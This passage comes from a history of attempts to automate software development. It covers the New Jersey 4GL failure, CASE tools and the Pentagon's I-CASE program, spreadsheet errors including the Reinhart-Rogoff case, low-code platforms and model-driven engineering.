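Singel also estimated that at least 70% of the work on the main system, including the detailed design, was still good, though the conversion might require some changes to the architecture. Price Waterhouse had an obvious interest in a high figure, but the estimate fits Meybohm's observation that the programs did what they were supposed to do. People had worked out most of what the system should do, but the programs written in the 4GL were too slow.

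The repaired system seems to have still been in use in 2002. That year, the State of New Jersey's *21st century security risks demand 21st century technology* described the division's computer system as 17 years old, which would date it to 1985, and its upgrades as "patchwork at best".

### What went wrong

INPUT concluded there was "enough blame for everyone", meaning the consultant, the client and the vendor. Some causes of the failure are more informative to a forecaster than others.

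The way the state bought and managed the system has the least to do with automation, because a project run this way could have gone badly in COBOL too. Officials were in a hurry and did not compare bids. They also took the project away from the computing office and chose Kline, a lawyer, to manage it. Donald Bianco, who had earlier run the computing office, agreed at the hearing that Kline lacked the background to oversee installing such a system. Bianco did not recall ever asking Price Waterhouse why it had chosen IDEAL.

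IDEAL's slowness is relevant to automation because it came with the language's main benefit. Programmers could leave the procedure to the system, but they then had less control over how much computing time it took. The early Fortran team had faced the same problem. In Brooks's terms, the difficulty was accidental and better tools could remove it, so the failure in New Jersey is weak evidence about what later tools could do.

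The decision to use IDEAL throughout the system was part of the architecture. The choice of language for each program depended on how many people would use the program at once and how long they could wait. A request for a report on overtime does not include these facts, which came from the work of the motor vehicle offices, so a 4GL given only such requests could not take them into account. People had to supply the facts and choose the language.

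A machine might also be able to make such a choice, since much of it depended on measurements a machine can take, such as how long a program runs. If Meybohm's account is right, a few experiments had already pointed to the problem in the spring of 1984, when it would have been much cheaper to fix. Price Waterhouse heard the warning and judged the risk acceptable. The same warning from an automatic test would have gone to the same people, working to the same deadline.

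### What survived

In 1985, INPUT expected 4GLs to be undervalued after being overrated. It had already seen people promote COBOL, database systems and structured programming, each as the final answer to the productivity problem, and then write them off when they fell short.

Many 4GL products did fade, but their central idea lives on in SQL, a database language that IBM researchers developed in the 1970s. The overtime report looks much the same in SQL as it did in FOCUS:

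```
SELECT DEPOT, SUM(OVERTIME)
FROM PAYROLL
WHERE MONTH = 'MARCH'
GROUP BY DEPOT
```

SQL was also slow at first. INPUT noted in 1985 that even after IBM had released DB2, its main SQL database, customers were being advised not to use it for large systems with many transactions. SQL databases later became the normal choice for such systems. Computers got much faster, and so did the query optimizer, the part of the database that estimates how much work each of several ways to answer a request would take and picks the one that needs the least. Programmers can also see which procedure the database is using. If it is reading the whole file to find the March records, they can add an index without changing the request.

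Report-writing tools also survived, and people with no programming training use them to lay out tables and charts from a company's data. ABAP, the language of the business software company SAP, began in the 1980s as a tool for preparing reports and grew into a language for whole applications. Professional programmers now write most ABAP code and much of the SQL inside large systems. They no longer write the steps for sorting records and printing totals, but they still design the databases and decide what the reports should count.

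## CASE tools: the Pentagon's plan for a standard toolset

In the 1980s, vendors also began selling tools for the design work that 4GLs left to people. They called these CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools. The consultancy Butler Cox (1988) noted that most people still used the term only for tools that supported analysis and design, though some had begun to apply it to tools for any stage of development. It expected that an integrated set that fully supported every stage would not be on sale for several years.

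"Upper" CASE tools helped analysts draw and store designs, while "lower" ones helped programmers write and test code. Integrated tools combined the two so that the computer could turn a stored design into a program. This was more ambitious than speeding up coding. Planning and coding together take half of a project in Brooks's schedule, so a tool that did both instantly would double the pace, while instant coding alone would increase it by 20%.

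In the early 1990s, the US Defense Department planned to require its own programmers to use one integrated toolset. It abandoned the plan in December 1995.

### From diagrams to code

An analyst designing the payroll system with an integrated tool might start with a diagram of the data, drawing a box for each kind of thing the company keeps records about, such as employees, depots and shifts. Lines between the boxes show that each employee belongs to one depot and works many shifts. Each box lists its fields, which for a shift are an employee number, a start time and an end time. A second diagram shows the processes, such as "Calculate weekly pay", which takes in the shifts and the hourly rate and passes a total to "Print pay slips".

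The tool keeps all of this in a shared database called a repository, where it can compare one diagram with another. Suppose the analyst writes that weekly pay includes a cold-weather allowance, but no box has a field for one. The tool lists the allowance as undefined, and the analyst adds it to the depot box. With paper diagrams, the gap might have gone unnoticed until a programmer needed the number. The tool can also find a process that receives no data, or a field that two analysts have given different lengths.

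These checks only compare parts of the design with each other. Suppose the payroll clerks count a Sunday night shift toward the week it ends in, but the analyst doesn't know this and writes a rule that counts it toward the week it starts in. Every field in the rule exists and holds the right kind of data, so the design passes these checks, and the company pays some people the wrong overtime.

Once the design passes its checks, a generator turns it into code. *Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (Banker and Kauffman, 1991) describes one such tool, High Productivity Systems (HPS). The investment bank First Boston built HPS because its trading software had to run across personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes, and the bank would otherwise have needed expensive specialists for each. Developers drew diagrams, laid out screens and reports, and wrote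 the processing steps in a single "rules language". Generators then produced COBOL, C and other code for the different machines.

HPS removed a good deal of what Brooks called accidental difficulty, because developers no longer had to know how each machine worked. They still had to know how the bank calculated a commission.

### Hand edits

Generated code matches the diagrams only until someone edits it directly. Suppose the payroll program stops the night before payday because a new depot's identifying code is longer than the program allows. A programmer finds the line in the generated COBOL and fixes it in ten minutes, but the repository still holds the old length limit.

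A month later, an analyst changes the overtime rule in the design and regenerates the program. The new code has the new rule but not the programmer's repair, so the program stops again. After this happens a few times, the programmers may decide to make all their changes in the COBOL. The diagrams then no longer match the program, so checking them does little to catch errors in it.

The team can avoid this by banning hand edits, but then every change has to go through the tool, including urgent fixes and changes its diagrams cannot express. Teams using model-driven engineering, which also generates code from formal models, later faced the same choice.

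### One toolset for the whole department

The Defense Department called its program I-CASE, for Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering. According to *Software Tools* (1993), a General Accounting Office audit for a Senate committee, the department planned to buy tools for planning, design, coding and testing, and connect them through a central repository. The contract committed the department to spending $20 million, but could be worth more than $1 billion over ten years.

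A February 1992 memorandum required the department's own staff to use I-CASE for all the information systems they developed. Outside contractors would have to deliver software that could be maintained with I-CASE.

No vendor yet sold the system the department wanted, one that could combine tools from different companies. One company's design tool had to store a field or a process in a form that another company's generator could read, but vendors mostly used their own formats. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, had counted about 250 efforts to set standards for connecting tools, 19 of them specifically for CASE. The department therefore divided its requirements into features that vendors had to supply at once, such as a code generator, and features that they might supply later. Bidders had to explain how they would add the later features, but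 the contract would not bind them to those plans.

GAO also found little evidence that CASE tools improved quality or productivity. Some organizations reported large gains and others none, and no vendor had published a controlled study. Defense officials replied that the software literature was full of reports of substantial gains. They also said that GAO had misread the Software Engineering Institute, whose main point was that the benefits were real but the evidence for them was still anecdotal. But the department's own risk assessment of April 1992 had found no objective evidence that CASE raised productivity or quality in every organization that adopted it.

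The best-known number in the audit is an estimate that CASE failed in 80% of the organizations that introduced it. GAO took this from a department briefing, which attributed it to industry experts. GAO did not name the experts or explain what they counted as failure, so the number is better evidence of pessimism in the industry than of the actual failure rate. The briefing blamed poor connections between tools, too little training, and a lack of standards or methods, none of which limits how much of software design a machine could do.

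The department planned 28 pilot projects to promote I-CASE by producing early successes, so it preferred small and medium-sized projects that would take 6 to 12 months. No single pilot would use the full range of tools. An official told GAO that the pilots would not test the effectiveness of I-CASE because the department expected it to work.

GAO recommended buying tools only for the pilots and using the pilots as real tests. The Defense Department objected in writing, but in May 1993 the deputy secretary ordered almost exactly what GAO had recommended and said the department would wait for the results before deciding whether to continue.

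### From a standard to a catalogue

The department awarded the contract to Logicon, a California company, in April 1994 and began supplying tools to the pilots, as GAO later recorded. In December 1995, the trade newspaper GCN reported in *Defense drops bomb on lofty I-CASE plan* that the department would no longer make I-CASE a mandatory standard. The $670 million contract would instead become a catalogue from which programmers could order individual tools.

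Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, told GCN that continuing the program as it stood would be "a waste of critical dollars". The department would stop paying anyone to connect commercial products into a single package. Paige's steering group had offered a choice between ending that integration work and canceling the program.

Many of the complaints were about price and choice. Users found the tools expensive, especially because they had to run them on Sun workstations. One industry source said people wanted to pick their own tools and use them on their own machines.

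The requirement that all tools be connected also kept useful products out. A vendor who wanted to add a tool first had to fit it into Logicon's software environment and repository, and a board of Defense officials could reject the result. Logicon spent nearly a year trying to add Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility (IEF), an integrated tool that many Defense programmers already used. The board wanted IEF fully connected before anyone could order it.

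Paul Strassmann, an early champion of I-CASE and the department's former chief information officer, regretted the loss of a different part of the plan. He had wanted to train the department's programmers to a common standard and have them all work the same way. Instead, he said, I-CASE had been "watered down into a bazaar where you can buy anything". Others told GCN that the plan had always been too ambitious, since thousands of programmers would have had to give up their own tools and habits.

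I-CASE is therefore weak evidence about how far a machine can automate design. The department dropped its standard over cost, integration between products and its programmers' preferences, before anyone had tested the full toolset on a large project. I-CASE is better evidence about how long an organization can take to adopt a tool, even when its leaders require it.

### Bought but not used

Private companies had also bought CASE tools that their staff did not use. Kemerer (1992) reported in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* that one year after introduction, 70% of CASE "tools and techniques" were never used, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used but not to capacity.

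Kemerer attributed these numbers only to "one study". The passage cites only his own working paper of November 1991, so a reader cannot learn from the article who carried out the study, how many organizations took part or what counted as a technique. Kemerer cited the same paper for two other surveys. In one, of more than 200 leading organizations, fewer than a quarter of the staff used CASE tools for the early stages of development. In the other, only 24% of 63 leading organizations used CASE at all. All three results indicate low use, but the 70% figure is too poorly documented to be strong evidence by itself.

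Howard and Rai's *Promise and Problems* (1993) provided firmer evidence from a survey mailed to 2,740 information systems departments in the United States. CASE tools were very widely purchased but rarely in everyday use. Departments used diagramming aids the most and reverse-engineering tools, which work out a design from existing code, the least.

Three years later, *A Structural Model for CASE Adoption Behavior* (Rai and Patnayakuni, 1996) reported that adoption was still low. The researchers sent questionnaires to about 2,700 departments, and the 405 (15%) that returned usable replies may not represent the rest. Rai worked on both studies and the mailings were almost the same size, so the two studies may share some data.

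A department may leave a good tool unused because nobody has time to learn it, so low use does not show that a tool is bad. Researchers often studied the effects of CASE by asking its users. Iivari (1995) complained that all the existing research on the effectiveness of CASE rested on users' perceptions, and studied what shaped those perceptions among 105 CASE users. Their opinions depended partly on how complex they found the tools and on the training they had received.

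### Reuse at First Boston

Iivari's complaint was a little too sweeping, because Banker and Kauffman had measured output at First Boston four years earlier. Their study is some of the best evidence for integrated CASE. The bank had committed $65 million in 1986 to HPS and a new set of trading systems. Banker and Kauffman analyzed 20 of the resulting projects, using the bank's labor records and a count of each program's function points. Function points measure a program's size by what it does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces, rather than by its lines of code.

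The projects delivered an average of 15.6 function points per month of one person's work in the first year and 121.6 in the second. Consultants had estimated that large financial institutions usually delivered eight to ten, so Banker and Kauffman reported an order-of-magnitude gain.

Part of the growth between the two years came from the bank building a larger share of online systems, which respond to users as they work. These yielded more function points per month than batch systems, which process many records unattended. Online systems made up five of the 13 projects in the first year and six of the seven in the second.

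| Function points per person-month | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online systems | 32.1 | 135.4 | 4.2 times |
| Batch systems | 9.4 | 38.4 (one project) | 4.1 times |
| All projects | 15.6 | 121.6 | 7.8 times |

For a given kind of system, then, productivity grew about fourfold instead of nearly eightfold, which is still a very large improvement for a single year.

The comparison with older methods is less certain. First Boston did not formally track productivity before 1987, so the baseline of eight to ten is an estimate from consultants, though managers at the bank thought it was about right. Seven managers told Banker and Kauffman that the same complex systems would have taken 115% longer on average with traditional tools. That is a speed-up of about 2.2 times, which is large but far below tenfold.

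Most of the gain seems to have come from reuse. HPS stored screens, reports and rules as separate objects in its repository, and developers could search for them by name or keyword and use them in new programs. On average, 55% of the objects in a program were new in the first year and 25% in the second. Banker and Kauffman estimated that each 1% fall in the share of new objects went with a 1.9% rise in productivity. By that estimate, the drop from 55% to 25% would by itself raise productivity about fourfold.

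Reuse saves design work as well as coding. Once someone at the bank has worked out how to calculate a commission, the next team can take the rule from the repository without going back to the traders. People still do the design, but only once. Companies that bought a standard payroll package instead of commissioning their own saved work in the same way.

Banker and Kauffman suggested that the repository might matter more than the rest of HPS, and they did not claim that reuse required an integrated tool. The projects they studied also suited reuse unusually well. The bank was building a family of related trading systems under common management, so one program could often use what another had already defined.

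### Fifty-seven projects

A broader study, *The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997), had more mixed results. With a grant from IBM and Boeing, the researchers followed more than 100 projects at 15 large companies over four years. Fifty-seven of the projects produced a working system. The researchers asked the teams how often they used each kind of tool, recorded costs and delays, and surveyed the managers and users who received the systems.

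Teams used CASE tools less in coding and testing than in analysis and design. Guinan and colleagues had expected the use of lower CASE tools to rise in these later phases, because vendors promised that automated design would lead to automated development.

Heavier use of the tools had no direct effect on user satisfaction or on labor cost per function point, but it was associated with longer delays. Use of lower CASE tools accounted for about a fifth of the variation in schedule overruns. Guinan and colleagues suggested that developers may have believed the advertising and promised to finish earlier than they could. If so, some of the delay came from bad forecasts rather than slow work.

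The results looked better for teams that also relied on structured methods, which are set procedures for analyzing a problem and documenting a design. Among teams that used both heavily, greater use was associated with higher ratings from managers but also with longer delays. It accounted for 51% of the variation in ratings and 58% of the variation in delays.

In their introduction, Guinan and colleagues described a "50 percent performance improvement" for these teams. This seems to confuse the share of variation explained with the size of the improvement. If tool use explains half of the variation in managers' ratings, it predicts well which projects managers liked, but the projects need not have been 50% better.

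Guinan and colleagues concluded that CASE tools may act as a "magnifier", helping well-organized teams and adding to the chaos in others. The Software Engineering Institute had given a similar warning about introducing CASE where development was already chaotic. The idea is plausible, but the study's evidence for it was modest. The results for the less organized teams were not statistically significant, and the researchers had data on delays for only 29 projects. They also split a small sample in several ways and compared four measures of performance each time, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

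### How much was learning cost?

CASE tools took time to learn, and a team often did worse on its first project with them. Kemerer collected several forecasts of how long the drop in productivity would last. One research firm expected productivity to return to its old level after about six months, while another expected the recovery to take more than a year for integrated tools. The newsletter *CASE Outlook* advised companies to plan for half the usual productivity for six months, the usual level for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that.

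A team of ten people on this last path would lose 30 person-months of work in the first six months and neither gain nor lose in the next six. After that it would gain three to five person-months every month, so it would take another six to ten months to make up the loss, or 18 to 22 months from when the company introduced the tool.

If this forecast was right, a manager who judged the tool after one year would see only a loss, and might reasonably abandon it. The Pentagon's pilots, at 6 to 12 months, would have ended before any gains appeared. The projects that Guinan and colleagues followed were planned to last 12 to 18 months, so teams new to their tools might have seen some gains, but mostly too few to make up for the early losses. But the forecast was a guess, as *CASE Outlook* itself noted that no quantitative studies existed. First Boston's managers, for their part, said that new developers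 became productive with HPS in only two months.

Companies also did little to shorten the learning period. In the study by Guinan and colleagues, teams received an average of less than two days of training in their tools, often months before they started using them. Teams with more training in the tools alone had more satisfied users but longer delays. When teams also had training in general development methods and project management, greater use of the tools was associated with shorter delays.

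Other studies also attributed problems with CASE to people and organizations. In *The Benefits of CASE*, Jones (1991) judged that most organizations were not ready to make full use of CASE. *Non-use phenomenon of CASE tools*, a study of Malaysian organizations, attributed non-use mainly to users, managers and vendors, and found technical faults mattered less.

Learning costs and poor management can therefore explain much, and perhaps most, of the low use of CASE. They don't explain why the expected gains were modest even for teams that got through the learning period. *CASE Outlook*'s forecast for an experienced team amounts to a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.5, about what Amdahl's law would predict for a tool that helps with drawing, checking and coding but leaves people to find out what users need.

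Adoption rates are therefore also a poor guide to what a technology can automate. The evidence for a limit comes from how the tools worked. A CASE checker had only the information about the payroll office that the analyst had entered, and more training for the analyst would not have changed that.

One project at First Boston is a small example of how an unsettled design can lower productivity. Banker and Kauffman studied 21 projects there but excluded this one from their analysis as an outlier because its productivity was so low. They attributed the low productivity to an interruption in the schedule and changes in what the program was supposed to do.

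## End-user programming: spreadsheets, Visual Basic and low-code tools

While companies struggled to get trained developers to use CASE tools, office workers were learning to program with spreadsheets, mostly without formal training. Programming by people whose job is something else, such as accountants, engineers and payroll clerks, is called end-user programming. *Twinkling lights and nested loops* (Nardi and Miller, 1991) reported that people had bought about five million spreadsheet programs for personal computers since 1986, and that only text editors had sold better.

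The spreadsheet came closer than any other tool of its time to letting people create software without programmers. Yet demand for professional programmers kept growing, and many spreadsheets contained errors their makers had not noticed.

### A program in a grid

Suppose a payroll clerk wants to know what overtime costs at one depot. The clerk types 40 names in column A, the overtime hours in column B and the hourly rates in column C. The clerk then types `=B2*C2*1.5` in cell D2 and copies it down the column, and the spreadsheet adjusts the row numbers. `=SUM(D2:D41)` at the bottom adds up the results. If the clerk corrects one person's hours, that person's overtime pay and the total change immediately.

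A clerk who enters a formula to total a column in a spreadsheet has written a program. The cells are its variables, and the formulas relate them to one another. The spreadsheet keeps track of which cells depend on which. In a conventional language, the clerk would have had to name the variables, reserve memory for them and write a loop to add them up.

Bonnie Nardi studied spreadsheet users at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory. Most of them normally used fewer than ten functions, according to her book *A Small Matter of Programming* (1993). They also coped well with conditions ("if the hours exceed 40, pay the higher rate"), which often confuse beginners in other languages. A condition in a spreadsheet affects only its own cell, so the user doesn't have to follow its effects through the rest of a program. One accountant described her formulas as simple, though some had eight "ifs" inside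 one another.

Spreadsheets succeeded in large part because their users already knew the work. A clerk who knows about a depot's cold-weather allowance doesn't have to explain it to an analyst or state every rule in advance. Nardi found that even users with three to five years' experience discovered what they needed as they went along. When a total looks wrong, the clerk remembers the missing allowance and adds a column, so some tacit knowledge gets into the program without anyone writing a specification.

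Spreadsheets work for beginners because results appear at once. Nardi argued that a beginner must be able to solve a real problem within a few hours, and spreadsheet users could. In the same time, someone learning a general programming language has usually only finished an exercise.

Spreadsheets also have a narrow domain. Accountants already add, average and round numbers in tables, so the built-in functions match their work. Nardi contrasted spreadsheets with HyperCard, an Apple tool for building sets of linked screens. HyperCard was more versatile, but anyone who wanted more than a simple prototype had to learn a language almost as complex as a conventional programming language. Rich and Waters noted, however, that a spreadsheet makes some programs remarkably easy to write and others "startlingly difficult".

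Professional programmers still helped build spreadsheets. Nardi and Miller interviewed 11 users and found that nearly all the spreadsheets in their offices were the work of several people. Betty, the finance chief of an eight-person start-up, built the company's basic spreadsheets herself, and a programmer named Buzz added graphs and the harder formulas. Ray, who managed a large finance department, had a programmer write menus to guide his staff through data entry. Many offices also had a "local developer", a colleague from the same field who liked computers and helped everyone else.

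The sample was small, with eleven people found through personal referrals, but a consultant told Nardi of a similar pattern among users of Metaphor, another end-user tool. The consultant said at least 80% of them never got beyond the simplest kind of program, in which a database query feeds a spreadsheet, which feeds a chart.

### Fifty-five million users and three million programmers

In 1995 the software engineer Barry Boehm predicted that the United States would have 55 million end-user programmers by 2005. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) revised the method behind that prediction in *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, replacing its undocumented assumptions with government data. They projected that 90 million Americans would use computers at work in 2012 and over 55 million of them would use spreadsheets or databases.

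Typing a list of names into a spreadsheet isn't programming, so the 55 million are only potential programmers. A longer report on the same work, *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, projected that over 13 million people would describe themselves as programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Whether the total is 55 million or 13 million, people who program as part of another job would far outnumber the professionals.

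Spreadsheets did not put professional programmers out of work. Nardi cited a survey which found that in 1990, about a decade after the first spreadsheets, the average company had a 29-month backlog of requested applications. The profession's growth rate is hard to determine because, as The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?* points out, the Bureau began tracking programmers only in 1972 and changed its categories in 1983 and 2000.

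Part of the explanation is that spreadsheets mostly did work that no company would have hired a programmer for, like the clerk's overtime sheet, which replaces a pocket calculator. Rich and Waters also argued that demand for software is extremely elastic, so when programming gets cheaper, people attempt applications that are "enormous rather than merely huge". Both effects would hide a real productivity gain from anyone looking for it in the number of programming jobs.

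### When other people depend on the spreadsheet

The overtime sheet works well while one clerk writes, uses and checks it. Suppose the finance director then asks every depot for the same figures, and the sheet spreads to 30 offices. The clerk leaves, and a new clerk notices that one employee's rate looks out of date and types the correct pay into column D, over the formula. The total is right that month, but when the hours change the next month, the typed number stays the same and the total is wrong.

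*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) called this mistake hardwiring and cited a survey that found it in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. Users can prevent it by locking the cells that contain formulas, but they did so in at most half of all spreadsheets.

Rich and Waters concluded that maintaining a complex spreadsheet "differs very little from maintaining a program". Someone has to find out what the formulas mean, change them without breaking others and make sure that every office has the new version. Professional programmers expect this work. *End User Software Engineering* distinguishes professionals, who are paid to ship and maintain software, from end users, who write programs to support their own goals.

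Many spreadsheets serve people other than their creators. Panko described a study of all 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in one organization, which rated 46% of them important or very important. In another study, 42% of 256 developers said their chief executive used the results of the spreadsheet they described.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected audits of spreadsheets in real use and experiments in which people built spreadsheets from a written problem.

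| Evidence | Spreadsheets | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Field audits, 1987 to 2000 | 367 | 24% |
| The field audits from 1997 onward | 54 | 91% |
| Experiments with 998 people | 1,170 | 51% |

The 24% is low mainly because of a 1992 audit of 273 spreadsheets that counted only errors large enough to increase a tax bill. The later audits used better methods, but many still ignored small mistakes. One counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if its results were off by at least 5%. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), a later review, reported errors in 94% of 85 closely inspected spreadsheets, most of them from the same audits. Commercial firms did much of the auditing, and their clients may have sent them unusually large or risky spreadsheets, so 94% is not a good estimate for spreadsheets in general.

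Errors are common even though people get most cells right. If each cell has a probability *e* of containing a mistake, and a total depends on *n* cells, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

assuming the mistakes are independent. In 14 experiments that Panko reviewed in 2016, people made mistakes in 3.9% of cells on average. At that rate, a total that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing a mistake, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance. If people made mistakes in only 1% of cells, the chances would still be 22% and 63%.

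Before testing, professional programmers are not much more accurate than spreadsheet users. About 10,000 inspections of industrial code found errors in roughly 2% to 4% of lines. But software companies spend about a third of their effort on formal testing, which reduces the rate to between 0.1% and 0.3%. Spreadsheet users, who do the coding themselves, rarely test in this way.

They also tend to think they don't need it. In one experiment, the typical student estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who was among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands.

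Inspecting spreadsheets for errors helps less than people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, participants found 60% of the errors on average. They caught typing mistakes in short formulas most easily, and were much worse at spotting faulty reasoning and missing items.

Nardi doubted that experiments like these reflected work in real offices. The users in her study checked one another's work, and she believed they usually removed the errors that mattered. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* likewise questioned whether laboratory results apply to the field. Some of Panko's evidence supports Nardi. In a 2000 experiment, 86% of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27% of groups of three. In an earlier experiment, though, pairs did no better than individuals, and 64% of groups of four still made errors. The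 audits are harder to dismiss because they found errors that colleagues' checks, if any, had missed.

### Five missing countries

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a short paper on whether countries with large public debts grow more slowly. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they grouped each country's years by the size of its debt. When debt exceeded 90% of a year's national output, growth averaged −0.1%, compared with about 3% or 4% in each of the lower-debt groups. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely.

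Three economists at the University of Massachusetts could not reproduce the result from the published data, so in April 2013 they asked for and received the original spreadsheet. They found that the countries were in rows 30 to 49 but the formula averaged only rows 30 to 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013, *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*).

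Of these five, only Belgium affected the −0.1%. Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90%, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the years when Australia and Canada did. The formula therefore averaged these seven numbers:

| Country | Years with debt above 90% | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.9% |
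| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% |

They add up to −0.5, which gives an average of −0.1% across the seven countries. Belgium had 25 years of high debt and grew by 2.6% on average. Including it raises the total to 2.1 and the eight-country average to 0.3%. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) acknowledged the mistake and gave the same corrected figure.

Herndon and colleagues calculated average growth of 2.2%. Most of the difference from the published figure came from the choice of years and the weighting of countries, not from the famous missing rows. New Zealand had five years of high debt, with average growth of 2.6%, but the spreadsheet used only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6% (miscopied as 7.9%). The spreadsheet also weighted each country equally, so that one year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Herndon and colleagues weighted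 each year equally instead.

A program could easily have caught the wrong range of rows, but it is much harder to say how a program should weight the countries. Herndon and colleagues conceded that 19 similar years in one country might not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year elsewhere. The data were uncertain too. When Reinhart and Rogoff added the missing New Zealand years, their average rose to either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical record of the country's growth they used. Rogoff (2013) admitted the coding error but rejected the critics' wider claims. The dispute was about what the average should measure, which is a question of specification.

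The spreadsheet displayed no warning, because an average of 15 rows is as valid a calculation as an average of 20. The error lasted three years, until people who doubted the result got access to the formulas.

### From Visual Basic to low-code

Microsoft released Visual Basic in 1991 to make it easier to write programs for Windows. The user drew a window on the screen, placed boxes and buttons in it, and then wrote a few lines of code for what each button should do. A pay calculator might have a button with this code behind it:

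```
Private Sub Calculate_Click()
    Pay.Text = Val(Hours.Text) * Val(Rate.Text)
End Sub
```

Before Visual Basic, a programmer needed pages of code just to open a window and respond to the mouse. Visual Basic removed most of that accidental difficulty, and a version inside Excel let spreadsheet users automate their own work. But anyone who wanted more than a few buttons had to learn variables, loops and other concepts that spreadsheet formulas had let people avoid. Many professionals used Visual Basic too, and it became an ordinary programming language with a good tool for drawing interfaces.

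Low-code platforms extend the idea to whole business applications. The user assembles an application from ready-made forms, tables and approval steps, and writes code only for what these can't do. ADTmag's *Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover* (2019) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that low-code would account for more than 65% of application development activity by 2024.

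Sales did grow quickly. Gartner (2021) expected the market to reach $13.8 billion that year, up 23% from 2020. But surveys by another research firm, SlashData, suggest that the 65% forecast was far too high. According to Dice's *Are Developers Actually Relying on Low-Code and No-Code Tools?* (2022), 46% of professional developers used such tools for some of their work, and only 4% used them for at least three quarters of it. Developers with over ten years of experience were especially likely to avoid them.

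SlashData found that by the third quarter of 2023, 57% of developers used low-code tools and 32% used them for at least a quarter of their work. Low-code therefore accounted for at most 38% of the average developer's work, assuming that the 32% used it for all their work and the other 25% who used it did so for a full quarter of theirs. The true share was probably much lower, since TechRepublic reported an average of about 20% from an earlier SlashData survey of 16,045 developers.

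The surveys don't quite settle the matter, because they ended shortly before 2024 and may have missed business users who build applications but don't think of themselves as developers. Gartner's phrase "application development activity" also leaves open how to compare a holiday request form with an airline's booking system. But Gartner later estimated that only 10% of software organizations used low-code as their main internal platform in 2024, and it now expects 60% by 2028.

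### Describing a program in English

Gartner's current definition of low-code platforms includes generative AI, and people can also ask an AI system for a program directly. In 1993, Nardi imagined a system that took a description in the user's own terms and wrote the program automatically, but concluded that such systems "must be left to the science fiction writers".

One of her reasons was that ordinary language would be "distressingly unnatural to the computer". AI systems have overcome that problem, and a payroll clerk can now describe an overtime application in English and try it a few minutes later. As with a spreadsheet, the person who knows the requirements creates the program and sees results quickly, but the program isn't limited to numbers in a grid.

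Nardi's other reason was that users often don't know what they want until they see it. She drew on studies by Nick Rousseau. In one, people saw the screens of an electronic diary, were told the screens were fixed, and were asked what functions they would like. Of their 85 comments, 38 were requests to change the screens. This is much less of a problem when users can change their minds and get a new version in minutes. Nardi thought the best approach would be a short first description followed by a series of prototypes, which is roughly how people work with AI systems today.

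Checking the result is harder. Suppose the clerk asks an AI system for a web application that shows employees their overtime pay. The clerk looks up a few people, compares the amounts with last month's pay slips and finds them correct. The clerk may never think to check whether one employee can see another's pay by changing a number in the web address. In a spreadsheet, the clerk can click on any cell and read its formula, but here the clerk can't read the code that controls who may see what, and nothing on the screen looks wrong if those rules are missing. Panko's experiments suggest that people are particularly bad at noticing omissions of this kind, even in spreadsheets they built themselves.

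An AI system might test for such faults without being asked, as a good professional would. It could also help users judge the program for themselves. In another of Rousseau's studies, people evaluating a diary program paid more attention to its features than to whether it would help with their work. They did this less when they had first described the tasks they needed it for.

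## Model-driven engineering: where generated code worked and where it did not

In model-driven engineering (MDE), professional developers make formal models of a program their main product and generate the code from them. *Vibe Modeling* (Cabot, 2025) describes low-code platforms as a continuation of this approach.

CASE vendors had promised much the same in the 1980s, but this time the results differed more clearly by field. Generated code became routine in the software that controls cars and aircraft, but in business software the gains were mostly small and the approach lost popularity.

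### From a model to a running program

The best-known version of MDE is Model Driven Architecture (MDA), from a trade association, the Object Management Group (OMG). According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, the group's members voted in September 2001 to base their standards on MDA. Companies kept having to rewrite working software because the technology underneath had changed. OMG wanted them to write one description of what a program does and keep it when they replaced the technology.

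In OMG's *MDA Guide Version 1.0.1* (2003), developers begin with a platform-independent model, which describes how the system works but not its platform (the database, server and other software it will run on). An architect then chooses a platform and adds labels, called marks, that show how to treat each part of the model on that platform. Transformation rules then convert the marked model into a platform-specific model, and a tool turns that into code.

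Suppose the payroll company wants a program to handle timesheets. The developers could model a timesheet as a state machine, which lists the states something can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Employee submits | Submitted |
| Submitted | Manager approves | Approved |
| Submitted | Manager rejects | Draft |
| Approved | Payroll runs | Paid |

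The architect chooses the programming language Java and a database, and gives the timesheet two marks that appear in OMG's guide, "Entity" and "Auditable". In this example, the first means that the program should store every timesheet permanently, and the second that it should log every change. The platform-specific model then has a database table with a column for the state, and a Java class with a method for each event. The generated code for an approval might look like this:

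```
void approve() {
    if (state != SUBMITTED) throw new IllegalStateException();
    state = APPROVED;
    auditLog.record(this, "approved");
    database.save(this);
}
```

If the company later replaces Java, it can keep the table of states and apply different transformation rules.

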